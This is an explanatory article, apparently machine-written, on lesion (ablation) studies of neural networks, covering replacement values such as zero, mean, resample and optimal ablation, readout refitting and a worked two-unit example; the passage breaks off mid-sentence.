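# Lesion studies of neural networks: how to ablate units and measure their importance

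## What does a lesion study of a neural network measure?

In a lesion study of a neural network, the experimenter disables part of a trained network, runs it again, and takes the loss of performance as a measure of that part's importance. The term comes from medicine, where a lesion is damage to tissue. Machine-learning researchers more often say ablation, and the two words are interchangeable here. The result is usually a single number, such as a drop of twelve percentage points. That number depends on how the experimenter disables the part, and different methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part.

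### Units, layers and readouts

An artificial neural network computes its answer in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on one number, called its activation or activity. A unit is any part of the network whose activity an experimenter can remove. It may be a single neuron. In convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, it is often a feature map, the grid of activities that one small filter produces as it slides across the picture. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, it is often an attention head, one of several parallel components in a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another.

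The readout is the function that turns a layer's activity into an answer. It is usually linear, a weighted sum of the activities plus a constant (the intercept). A network's own readout is its last layer, but an analyst can also fit a new one, called a decoder or probe, to a middle layer to find out what information that layer's activity contains. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, fitted decoders to AlexNet, an image classifier that had not been trained to count. They showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots, and a linear decoder estimated the number of dots from the 43,264 activities of one layer.

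Training runs the network on examples with known answers, computes a loss (a number that grows with the size of the errors) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A common loss for numerical answers is the mean squared error. For classification, experimenters mostly report accuracy, the share of correct answers. A network can do well on examples it has in effect memorised, so experimenters measure performance on held-out data, which was not used in training. In a lesion study, the held-out data should also not be used to choose which units to remove, because the unit that looks most important on one batch of examples is probably ahead partly by luck. For instance, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) picked the five heads with the largest effects out of 144 on one part of the data, then measured the effect of those five on another part.

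### The steps

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran about as plain a lesion study as one could wish for. Their network reads handwritten digits from small images of 784 pixels. The pixels feed 20 neurons, those feed 10 more, and 10 outputs give a score for each digit. After training on 60,000 images it classified 94.6 per cent of 10,000 held-out images correctly. The study then went through the steps that nearly all lesion studies share:

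1. Choose the units. Meyes and colleagues took the 20 neurons of the first layer one at a time. Other studies remove groups, or a random share of a component.
2. Replace their activity with something that carries no information about the current input. Here the experimenters set all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero, which in this network makes its output zero for every image. Zero is only one possible replacement value; the unit's average activity is another.
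3. Refit something, or leave everything as it was. Meyes and colleagues changed no other weight in this experiment. Refitting the readout at this point is optional, and some studies report the result both with and without it, as *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) does.
4. Measure performance again on the same held-out data.
5. Subtract the new figure from the old one.

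The effect on accuracy varied widely between neurons. Removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing neuron 6 lowered it by 1.4. Removing neuron 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly because the network got worse at recognising the digit 1. Removing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points. These figures come from one training run of one small network, so they give no reason to expect a counterpart to neuron 12 in other networks.

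The choice of performance measure matters, as neurons 19 and 3 show. Removing a unit may barely change average accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy on one class, which is why *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) records the drop for each class as well as the overall drop. Measures other than accuracy can also be used. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned a tiny network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders and measured its score, which averaged 337 points when the network was intact, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing either of two of its neurons raised the score, so importance in this sense can be negative.

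Some researchers prefer a ratio to a difference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after the lesion to performance before it. For neuron 12 of the digit network, that gives 1 − 50.1/94.6, or about 0.47. Blind guessing among ten digits is right about 10 per cent of the time, so a lesion that reduced the network to guessing would score about 0.89 rather than 1. Scores from tasks with different guessing rates are therefore not directly comparable.

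*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same procedure at a larger scale, ablating neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with about 32 billion weights. In every domain of tasks tested, neurons tied to that domain mattered more for it than neurons tied to other domains.

### Where the method comes from

Neuroscientists have done lesion studies for about two centuries. In the late eighteenth century, Franz Gall proposed that different faculties sit in different parts of the brain, and the French physician Pierre Flourens tested the idea by damaging the brains of animals. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that his instruments were too crude for precise lesions and that small lesions produced no specific deficit, so he removed whole structures. Animals lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum,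 and movement and judgement without the cerebrum. He concluded that cognitive functions are spread diffusely over the cerebrum, but this conclusion may have reflected the limits of his instruments as much as the organization of the brain.

Later work on human patients pointed towards localisation. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* traces this work from Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke in the nineteenth century to the patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories after surgery had removed much of his hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied him, and his deficit led researchers to infer that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. Such evidence is appealing because it runs from cause to effect, but nobody controls the damage. Seghier and Price (2023) point out in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* that strokes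 follow the layout of blood vessels, so harmless damage tends to accompany the damage that causes the symptom, and telling the two apart takes many patients.

An artificial network has none of these problems. The experimenter can silence exactly one unit, record how every other unit responds, then restore it and repeat with the next. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) contrasts this with the technical difficulty of silencing single neurons in a living brain. The logic is otherwise the same, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal account of such experiments, describes brain lesions and network ablations as one kind of intervention.

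Engineers came to the method through pruning, which means deleting weights or units from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. To prune well, they need to know which deletions will do little harm. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) traces the idea to work by Sietsma and Dow in 1988 and LeCun and colleagues in 1990. An engineer may compute the same number for each unit as a lesion researcher, but is looking for the units that matter least rather than most. Four of the 20 neurons in the digit network, including number 6, had so little effect that Meyes and colleagues called them top candidates for pruning.

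According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Allen Newell introduced the term "ablation" for removing components of a technical system to see what each contributes. In deep learning, "ablation study" has since come to cover almost any comparison of designs, such as when the developers of a new model train it with and without some component and report that the component helps. The component in such a comparison is usually missing from the start of training, whereas a lesion study removes it from a network that has already been trained with it.

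### Why remove a unit instead of watching it

Recording a network's activity is easier than removing it, and it often finds units that closely track some variable. But a network may not use all the information in its activity. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and one of its neurons happens to track the brightness of the background. A decoder could read brightness from that neuron with high accuracy. If the later layers give the neuron a weight near zero, however, it has almost no effect on the network's answer, and recording the neuron alone would not reveal this.

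*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks trained on language tasks encode linguistic properties that the task does not require. In their survey, Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish between information that an analyst can recover from an activation and information that the model's computation uses.

A lesion directly tests whether a network uses a unit, by changing the unit's activity and observing the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of ablations in language models, calls degraded performance after a lesion "a reasonable definition of importance". A large drop in performance is good evidence that something downstream depended on the unit's activity, but a small drop is weaker evidence that nothing did. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns, a second pathway may carry the same information, so the network can do without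 a unit that it normally uses.

### Two meanings of importance

A lesion study can measure two kinds of importance. Reliance is how much the trained system depends on a unit. To measure it, the experimenter ablates the unit, leaves all remaining weights unchanged, including those of the readout, and records the drop in performance. Unique contribution is what the unit supplies that the rest of the layer could not. To measure it, the experimenter ablates the unit, fits a new readout to the remaining units, and records how much performance is still missing.

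A readout can rely heavily on a unit that makes no unique contribution, and the reverse is also possible. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates, which can be pictured as two units. A layer holds a binary answer y twice, so its activity is (y, y), and the readout uses only the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, y). The existing readout then has no information about y and its accuracy collapses, so reliance is as high as it can be. A newly fitted readout takes y from the second copy and loses no accuracy, so the unique contribution is zero. The reverse happens when a unit holds useful information that no other unit holds, but the trained readout gives it a weight of zero. Removing the unit changes no answer, yet a readout fitted to the whole layer would be more accurate than any readout fitted without it.

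Neurologists face a version of this problem. Seghier and Price ask whether a brain region can be called necessary if the symptoms of damaging it last only until the surviving circuitry adapts, and they use the word "critical" instead. A living brain partly refits itself after an injury, but the experimenter decides whether to refit an artificial network with fixed weights.

Design comparisons are closer to the second meaning, since the whole network learns without the missing part. Hütten and colleagues report two results for DETR, a network that finds objects in images. When its developers left out all the blocks of its encoder (the stage that processes image features) before training, the detection score fell by 3.9 points. When Hütten and colleagues zeroed half of the attention weights they targeted in the encoder of the trained network, a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the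 objects fell by 39 points. The two drops can't be compared directly, because the scores and the removed parts differ. But the larger drop after training is what one would expect if a network can learn to work without a part that it would rely on heavily if trained with it.

Which meaning is right depends on the question. Reliance is the right measure for learning how a finished model arrives at its answers, while unique contribution is right for learning where information sits, or how small a layer could be if it came with a new readout. It is a mistake to measure one and report the other. Much of Jiang's criticism is aimed at studies that treat a drop under a fixed readout as proof that the model needed the information, when a refitted probe would have found the information still there. Cho and colleagues avoid this mistake. When they remove part of AlexNet's activity and their decoder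 gets worse, they state that the damage shows how much that decoder relies on the removed activity, not whether a refitted decoder could recover the quantity. Their result also applies only to their own decoder, which reads AlexNet's activity, and not to AlexNet's classifications.

### A two-unit example

Two units are enough to make the difference exact. Call their activities x₁ and x₂. Across inputs each has mean 2 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The target, the number that the system should report, is their sum plus noise:

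y = x₁ + x₂ + ε

The noise ε has mean zero and variance σ², and it is independent of both units. The target therefore has mean 4 and variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 + σ² = 3.8 + σ². The readout is linear with an intercept b:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Least-squares fitting gives each unit a weight of 1 and sets the intercept to 0. The only remaining error is the noise ε, so the mean squared error of the intact system is σ². No readout could do better, because the two units contain no information that predicts ε. All these values assume unlimited data, so they are exact and unaffected by chance differences between training and held-out examples.

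The numbers are not arbitrary. The mean lies away from zero because that is common in real networks; a neuron whose nonlinear function turns negative sums into zero, for example, has a positive average unless it is always silent. The correlation makes the units partly redundant, since either one accounts for 81 per cent (0.9²) of the variance of the other. And the two units are alike in every respect, with the same mean, variance and weight, so when two ways of lesioning unit 1 give different results, the difference comes from the method and not from the unit. The importance of a unit is the rise in mean squared error that its lesion causes:

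importance = (mean squared error after the lesion) − σ²

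## What should replace the activity of an ablated unit?

To lesion unit 1 in the two-unit example, an experimenter has to replace x₁ with some number, because the readout still multiplies its first input by w₁ and adds the result to the total. In larger networks, too, later layers take an input from the ablated unit on every example, and usually no value of that input means "unit absent". The choice of number changes the measured importance by a factor of five in the two-unit example, and by a factor of about nine for a typical component of one real language model.

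### Five replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the common methods into one notation. Write A(x) for the unit's normal activity on input x, and M(x, a) for the network's output on x when the experimenter sets that activity to a and changes nothing else. The intact output, M(x), is then M(x, A(x)). The methods differ only in a:

- Zero ablation: a = 0.
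- Mean ablation: a = E[A(X′)], the unit's average activity over a reference set of inputs X′.
- Resample ablation: a = A(X′), its activity on a single input X′, picked at random without regard to x.
- Counterfactual ablation: a = A(π(x)), where π turns x into a similar input that lacks the information the task needs.
- Optimal ablation: a = a*, the constant that minimises the average loss E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

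For a feature map or an attention head, a is a grid or a vector instead of a single number. An experimenter can also vary the strength of the lesion by moving the activity only part of the way towards a.

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. Its loss L compares the lesioned output with the intact output rather than with the correct answer, so a lesion can never count as an improvement. By contrast, two lesions in Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network did count as improvements.

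Counterfactual ablation needs a partner for every input. One much-studied task, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which a language model should complete with "John". The partner prompt has the same wording with other, randomly chosen names. An attention head's activity on the partner still fits the sentence but does not depend on who received the apple in the original. Many tasks have no such partner, because changing the relevant information also changes the position of the words. Li and Janson give the example of adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of", which shifts every later word by one position, so the activities no longer line up with those on the original prompt.

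Total ablation replaces a unit's activity with a value that is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition. Counterfactual ablation does not, because π(x) depends on x. The older practice of adding random noise to A(x) also fails, because the noisy value still depends on x.

### The running example: 5, 1 and 2

Put a constant c in place of x₁ and leave the readout alone. The error of the lesioned system is w₁(x₁ − c) + ε, so its mean squared error rises by

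w₁² × [variance + (mean − c)²]

With a weight of 1, a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the importance of unit 1 is:

- under zero ablation, w₁²(variance + mean²) = 1 + 4 = 5
- under mean ablation, w₁² × variance = 1
- under resample ablation, 2w₁² × variance = 2

Four of the five points of error under zero ablation come from removing the unit's mean. This lowers the readout's answer by 2 on every input, taking its average from 4 to 2, and refitting the intercept alone would correct it. Mean ablation leaves only the error from losing x₁'s deviation from its average on each input. Resampling adds the same amount of error again, because the replacement also varies, in a way unrelated to the target.

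The result for zero ablation also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If we add 10 to x₁ on every input and subtract 10 from the intercept, the system gives exactly the same answers. Mean ablation still increases the loss by 1 and resampling by 2, but zero ablation now increases it by 1 + 12² = 145.

A counterfactual lesion can give a lower importance than any of these. If x₁ on the partner input has the same mean and variance as the original x₁ and correlates with it at 0.8, the importance is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. This is low because the partner's x₁ carries information about the original, so it does not show that the unit matters less. The correlation of 0.9 between the two units affects none of these results, because a fixed readout does not use x₂ to estimate a missing x₁.

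### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from a lesion into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input x that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value. That value may match the unit's activity on a different input, so that the network processes x partly as if it were that input. It may also match no input, or be inconsistent with the activities of the remaining units, and push later activities to values that never occurred in training.

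For example, suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs, tells them apart by one component alone, and is always certain and right. If that information is deleted, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each class. The loss, measured here by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's activity on the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong class and the loss is infinite, even though the original activity is equally absent in both cases.

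In the running example, deletion accounts for 1 point. The other 4 points under zero ablation and the other 1 under resampling are spoofing.

Researchers often prefer resampling because it inserts only values that the unit actually takes. Each value is realistic on its own but not in combination with the values of the other units. In the example, x₁ and x₂ normally rise and fall together, but resampling may set x₁ to 4 while x₂ is 0, a pair that almost never occurs in the intact system. Li and Janson point out that in real networks, the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine any one neuron's value, so nearly every intervention creates a combination that the network has never processed.

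Training with dropout, which sets random units to zero at each step, can make zero a harmless replacement value because later layers learn to work with it. But this requires training a new network, when the aim was to study an existing one. Dropout also leads a network to spread the same computation over many units, which makes the importance of any single unit harder to measure.

### The best constant

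In the formula above, the term (mean − c)² is smallest, at zero, when c equals the mean. So in the running example, optimal ablation and mean ablation are the same, and both give 1. Li and Janson show that the two are the same whenever the loss is squared error and the output is linear in the ablated activity, with coefficients that are independent of that activity. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning, derives a similar result from an approximation of the loss near the observed activities. Under that approximation, the mean is the best constant if the loss has zero slope at the observed activity for every example and the same curvature across examples.

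Nonlinear layers can easily break these conditions. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half. Two rectified neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative, receive this activity and together compute its distance from 2. That distance is always 2, so the changes in the unit's activity don't affect the network's output. Zero ablation and resampling correctly leave the output unchanged. Mean ablation sets the activity to 2, a value the unit never takes, and the output falls to 0 on every input, giving a squared error of 4. The optimal constant is either 0 or 4, and the mean gives the largest error of any value between them.

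There is no formula for a* in real networks, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, the same method used to train networks.

They also prove that no total ablation can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the unit's activity on every input, and let a* be the value that minimizes g. Any total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution; zero and mean ablation draw the same number each time. Since the draw is independent of the input, the inputs that receive a particular value a are a representative sample of all inputs, and their average loss is g(a). The loss of the whole method is therefore an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the smallest value, g(a*). The proof fails without independence, which is why the counterfactual lesion above could have a loss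 of 0.4 when the best constant has a loss of 1. It follows that any loss above g(a*) comes from spoofing, because the constant a* carries no more information about the input than the other methods' replacements do.

Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by ablating its 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers) one at a time on the indirect-object task.

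| Replacement | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation produced about nine times the loss of optimal ablation, and mean ablation about three times. Most of what the older methods measured on this task was therefore spoofing. Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the components, and 0.590 is low enough that zero ablation would often identify different components as important. Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the standard of comparison because a partner prompt differs in only a few words, so the replacement rarely conflicts with the rest of the sentence. But counterfactual ablation leaks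 information about the input, so close agreement with it is supporting but inconclusive evidence for optimal ablation. The figures also come from one small model and one task.

### Is "best achievable" the right standard?

Li and Janson want to know the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. The first section defined reliance for the model as it stands, and a fitted constant goes slightly beyond that because the experimenter uses task data to find it. In the running example, the constant has the same effect as refitting the intercept. For an attention head, the constant is a whole vector, and in the GPT-2 experiment it is a separate vector for most positions in the text, so it needs testing on held-out data.

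Li and Janson concede that a well-chosen constant may activate a mechanism that the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely when the task is complex, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. This argument is weaker for highly redundant networks, where optimal ablation may understate how much the network relies on a unit. Optimal ablation can also overstate the damage from deleting a unit. If the unit normally carries strong and exact information, every possible value may indicate some particular input, so no constant is neutral.

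Optimal ablation still leaves all the weights unchanged, and a constant cannot restore the lost information about the input. But it gives the best of the five estimates of how much a network uses what a unit computes about each input. If the readout is roughly linear, the mean is a substitute that takes little compute. Zero is the right choice for measuring what happens when the unit is removed and nothing else changes. For example, if an engineer deletes unit 1 without adjusting the intercept, the error will rise by 5.

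### When the mean does more damage than zero

Zero ablation can be gentler than mean ablation, although the running example suggests otherwise. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) clamped more and more feature maps to a fixed value in 11-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes). Accuracy fell significantly less when that value was zero than when it was the map's mean, computed separately for each position in the map, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

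A likely explanation, which they did not test, is that their networks used rectified units, which are often silent. If a unit's activity is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes, whereas zero is exactly right for 90 per cent of images. With a linear readout and squared error, the mean would still do slightly better, because the unit's variance is 9 and its mean square is 10. Nonlinear later layers could easily reverse such a small advantage. Using the mean probably works even less well when many maps are clamped at once. Setting them all to their means gives the next layer a faint trace of every feature together, which no photograph produces, while setting them all to zero gives it roughly what it would receive from a picture without those features.

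*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) also found little use for the mean in early tests on neurons in the attention layers. The study pruned neurons from language models and tried to compensate by adding their average contribution to the output bias.

Units with nearly constant activity are the opposite case. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) points out that zeroing such a unit makes it look important if its constant is far from zero, although it carries no information. If its constant contribution is added to the next layer's bias (the constant that each neuron adds to its sum), the unit can be removed without loss. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) does this for the neurons whose activity varies least, adding their mean activities, multiplied by their outgoing weights, to the next layer's bias. In the running example,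 the same step turns the readout into ŷ = 2 + x₂.

So which value disrupts a network less depends on the network. The two are easy to compare on the network being studied, and a histogram of the unit's activity will often show which one the unit rarely takes.

### Recent comparisons

The largest recent difference between the effects of replacement values is for registers in vision transformers. These networks divide a picture into patches and keep a vector of activity for each; registers are a few extra vectors that belong to no patch. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced the registers after every layer of DINOv3, a network trained without labels. A linear readout of the intact features classified 62.0 per cent of images correctly. Accuracy fell to 25.4 per cent when the registers were set to zero,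 but stayed between 62.0 and 62.1 per cent when they were replaced with their means, with random noise of matching mean and variance, or with registers from other images.

The network needs ordinary-looking values in the registers, but not the values for the particular image it is classifying. Zero ablation alone would have wrongly suggested that the registers hold information vital to classification. Mean ablation can also do harm. In the same study, when Parodi and colleagues replaced the vector that summarises the whole image with its mean, accuracy dropped to 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes and no better than zeroing the vector.

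*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activity into its mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study used zero ablation because the forms of mean ablation it tried often separated groups of heads only weakly. But weak separation may be the correct result if the groups' contributions are mostly constant across inputs. The study treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

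In other comparisons, the choice of replacement mattered less. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked as the most important of 24 groups of components for recalling facts, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the activity on another input, though the size of the effects varied. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, small sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a task. Using zero ablation, they found that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on that task. The conclusion held when they used mean ablation instead.

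The choice of replacement matters much more when an experimenter keeps a circuit and ablates everything else than when they ablate the circuit itself. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested both cases on the components it had identified as necessary for a prediction. When it removed them, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept only them, the original prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases under zero ablation and in 3 per cent under resample ablation. Some of the discarded components normally lower the predicted word's score, and zeroing them removes that effect, so the score can even rise above its level in the intact model. The higher survival rate under zero ablation is therefore not evidence for the circuit.

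The choice of replacement also affects the accuracy of methods that estimate importance without running every lesion. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that some gradient-based methods predicted the effect of counterfactual replacement well but were much worse at predicting the effect of replacing activity with zeros.

Replacing an activity with even a carefully chosen mean may do damage unrelated to lost content. The replacement shifts the activity, and the network may be fragile to any shift of that size at that place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this by also applying the shift with its components shuffled, which keeps its size but breaks its relation to what the block had computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer, mean-ablating one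 block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average. The shuffled shifts lowered it by almost the same amount (the 90 per cent interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points). In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, mean ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled shift did, so the test can detect the effect of lost content. Ablating a single MambaVision block did so little damage that lost content could have explained only a small effect.

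### Which data should the mean come from?

Mean ablation requires a reference set, and the set's composition seems to matter more than its size. Parodi and colleagues varied theirs from 100 to 5,000 images, and accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. Kousar and Zia used only 256 images, which were also part of their test set. When they measured the effects again on images outside any reference set, none changed by more than 0.024 points.

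The inputs used to compute the mean determine which information the lesion removes. Suppose the experimenter tests unit 1 on a subset of inputs where x₁ averages 3, with the same variance of 1, but uses the mean of 2 from all inputs. The importance is then 1 + (3 − 2)² = 2 instead of 1, because of the same kind of offset that inflates zero ablation. The subset's own mean avoids the offset, but it preserves whatever the subset has in common. If a head's activity indicates in every indirect-object prompt that someone is giving something to someone, its mean over those prompts contains that information, and mean ablation will show no loss. The mean over ordinary text would be different, and replacing the head's activity with it could do damage. A study should therefore choose the inputs for the mean to match its question.

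For text and images, the mean activity can be computed separately at each position or over all positions. Morcos and colleagues kept a separate mean for each position in a feature map, which preserves information about where the feature tends to appear, while Kousar and Zia averaged each channel over all positions. Separate means can leak information. For example, Li and Janson found that only their longest prompt reached the last word position, so the mean there was that prompt's own activity. They fixed this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

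### Activations or weights?

Experimenters can silence a unit by overwriting its activity as the network runs or by editing its weights. Morcos and colleagues stress that they overwrote the activity. The two methods are sometimes equivalent. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a shared running total, so zero ablation has the same effect as deleting the component, and mean ablation has the same effect as replacing it with a constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this equivalence to make smaller models from lesioned ones.

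Ablating a unit by editing its weights goes wrong when a constant term remains. If the experimenter zeroes a neuron's incoming weights but leaves its bias, the neuron outputs the same value on every input, determined by the bias alone. This is still a total ablation, but the replacement value is arbitrary. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* sets both the weights and the bias to zero for this reason.

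Batch normalisation, a step that many convolutional networks apply between a filter and its rectifier, adds further constants. In a trained network it turns a filter's output z into

γ(z − m)/s + β

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of z, stored during training, and γ and β are learned. Take m = −4, s = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0. Zeroing the filter's weights and bias gives z = 0, and the normalised value is (0 + 4)/2 = 2 at every position of every image. The experimenter meant to silence the map and has instead fixed it two standard deviations above its average. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) warns pruners about such leftover constants and sets the unit's normalisation parameters to zero as well. With γ and β at zero the output really is zero. Overwriting the activity after the rectifier avoids the problem.

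"Mean ablation" is ambiguous unless researchers specify where they took the mean. In the same example, setting z to its mean of −4 gives a normalised value of 0, and the rectifier then outputs 0. This is a zero ablation of the unit's final activity, whose mean is positive.

Batch normalisation must also use its stored statistics. In training mode, it instead computes the mean m and standard deviation s from each batch. If a map is held at any constant before normalisation, z then equals m everywhere and the output is β, so zero and mean ablation give identical results.

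## Should the readout be refitted after each ablation?

Mean ablation of unit 1 in the two-unit example turns the readout into ŷ = 2 + x₂. This readout makes poor use of unit 2, because the units correlate at 0.9 and x₂ therefore carries most of the missing information about x₁. Fitting a new readout to x₂ alone gives ŷ = 0.2 + 1.9x₂, with a mean squared error of σ² + 0.19. The importance of unit 1 is therefore 1 with the old readout and 0.19 with the new one.

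The drop in performance after an ablation measures the readout's reliance on the unit if the readout is kept fixed, and the unit's unique contribution if the readout is refitted. Whether to refit therefore depends on which of the two the study is about. For a linear readout, a short derivation gives the exact relation between them.

### The two costs for a least-squares readout

Suppose an experimenter fits a linear readout with an intercept to n examples by least squares. Let xᵢ be a unit's activity on example i, x̄ its mean activity over the examples, w its weight in the readout, and eᵢ the intact readout's error on example i. The unit's centred sum of squares is S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², which is n times the variance of its activity.

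Mean ablation with fixed weights takes w(xᵢ − x̄) away from the readout's answer, so the error on example i becomes eᵢ + w(xᵢ − x̄). The sum of squared errors is then

Σeᵢ² + 2wΣeᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) + w²S

The middle term is zero because least squares leaves errors that sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every unit in the readout. Otherwise, a small change to the intercept or a weight would reduce the squared error further. So the lesion raises the squared error by w²S.

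For the refitted lesion, split the activity into two parts, xᵢ = x̂ᵢ + δᵢ, where x̂ᵢ is the best linear prediction of xᵢ from the other units and δᵢ is what that prediction misses. R² is the share of S that the prediction accounts for, so Σδᵢ² = S(1 − R²). A new readout can reproduce wx̂ᵢ exactly, because x̂ᵢ is itself a weighted sum of the other units plus a constant. It can reproduce none of wδᵢ, which is uncorrelated with all of them. The errors become eᵢ + wδᵢ, and the cross term vanishes for the same reason as before. The rise in squared error is therefore:

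- with the weights fixed, w²S
- with the readout refitted, w²S(1 − R²)

The first divided by the second is 1/(1 − R²). Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor and use it to measure how much correlations among a regression's inputs increase the uncertainty of a weight. The factor depends only on the activities, so it is the same for any target. For unit 1, R² is 0.81, so the factor is 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

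The derivation also shows that refitting is equivalent to choosing a particular replacement value. Keeping the old readout and replacing x₁ with its best prediction from x₂, which is 0.2 + 0.9x₂, again gives the output 0.2 + 1.9x₂ and raises the loss by 0.19. Because this replacement still depends on the current input, though only through x₂, it is not a total ablation, and it can raise the loss by less than the best constant does.

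### What may adjust after a lesion

After ablating a unit, an experimenter can let less of the network change than the readout, or much more. The table lists the options from strictest to most permissive, with the importance of unit 1 under each.

| What may change after the lesion | Importance of unit 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with zero in place of the activity | 5 |
| The replacement constant or the intercept | 1 |
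| The readout | 0.19 |
| All later layers | at most 0.19 |
| The whole network, starting from its trained weights | as low as 0 |
| A new network, trained without the unit | as low as 0 |

Through the fifth row, each option allows everything the row above it allows, so if every fit finds its best solution, the loss on the fitting data can only fall or stay the same from one row to the next.

The second row lists the constant and the intercept as one option because they are equivalent for a linear readout. If zero replaces xᵢ, the error on example i is eᵢ + wxᵢ. The best correction to the intercept is the average of these errors, which is wx̄ because the eᵢ average to zero. The corrected errors are eᵢ + w(xᵢ − x̄), the same as in mean ablation. In the example, the intercept moves from 0 to 2 and the increase in loss falls from 5 to 1. The same argument works for any other constant. A new intercept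 doesn't improve resample ablation, because the replacements already have the right average, so the increase in loss stays at 2.

Refitting the whole readout makes the choice among zero, mean and resample ablation almost irrelevant. The new intercept absorbs any constant, and resampled activity carries no information about the current input, so with enough data it gets a weight of zero. The measured effects of 5, 1 and 2 all become 0.19. Counterfactual ablation is an exception, because a new readout can learn to use any information the partner input carries about the original. The replacement value also matters when the unit is several layers below the readout, because the layers in between process it with their old weights and a new readout can't fully undo that processing.

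Retraining all later layers would help in the example only if a nonlinear function of x₂ predicted x₁ better than a straight line does. Retraining the whole network can also change what the remaining units compute. If unit 2 came to carry x₁ + x₂, losing unit 1 would not hurt performance. We would then learn that the task can be done with one unit, but very little about what unit 1 did in the trained network. A new network can adjust the same weights as a retrained one, but it starts from a different point and may settle on a different solution. The design comparisons in the first section, such as DETR trained without its encoder blocks, belong in this last row.

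### Why importance can be negative on held-out data

Neither w²S nor w²S(1 − R²) can be negative, but both describe the examples used for fitting. On held-out data, a refitted readout sometimes does better without the unit. Each weight estimated from n examples adds roughly σ²/n to the held-out error, because the fit partly follows the noise, and the lesioned readout has one weight fewer. The expected held-out importance of unit 1 is therefore about

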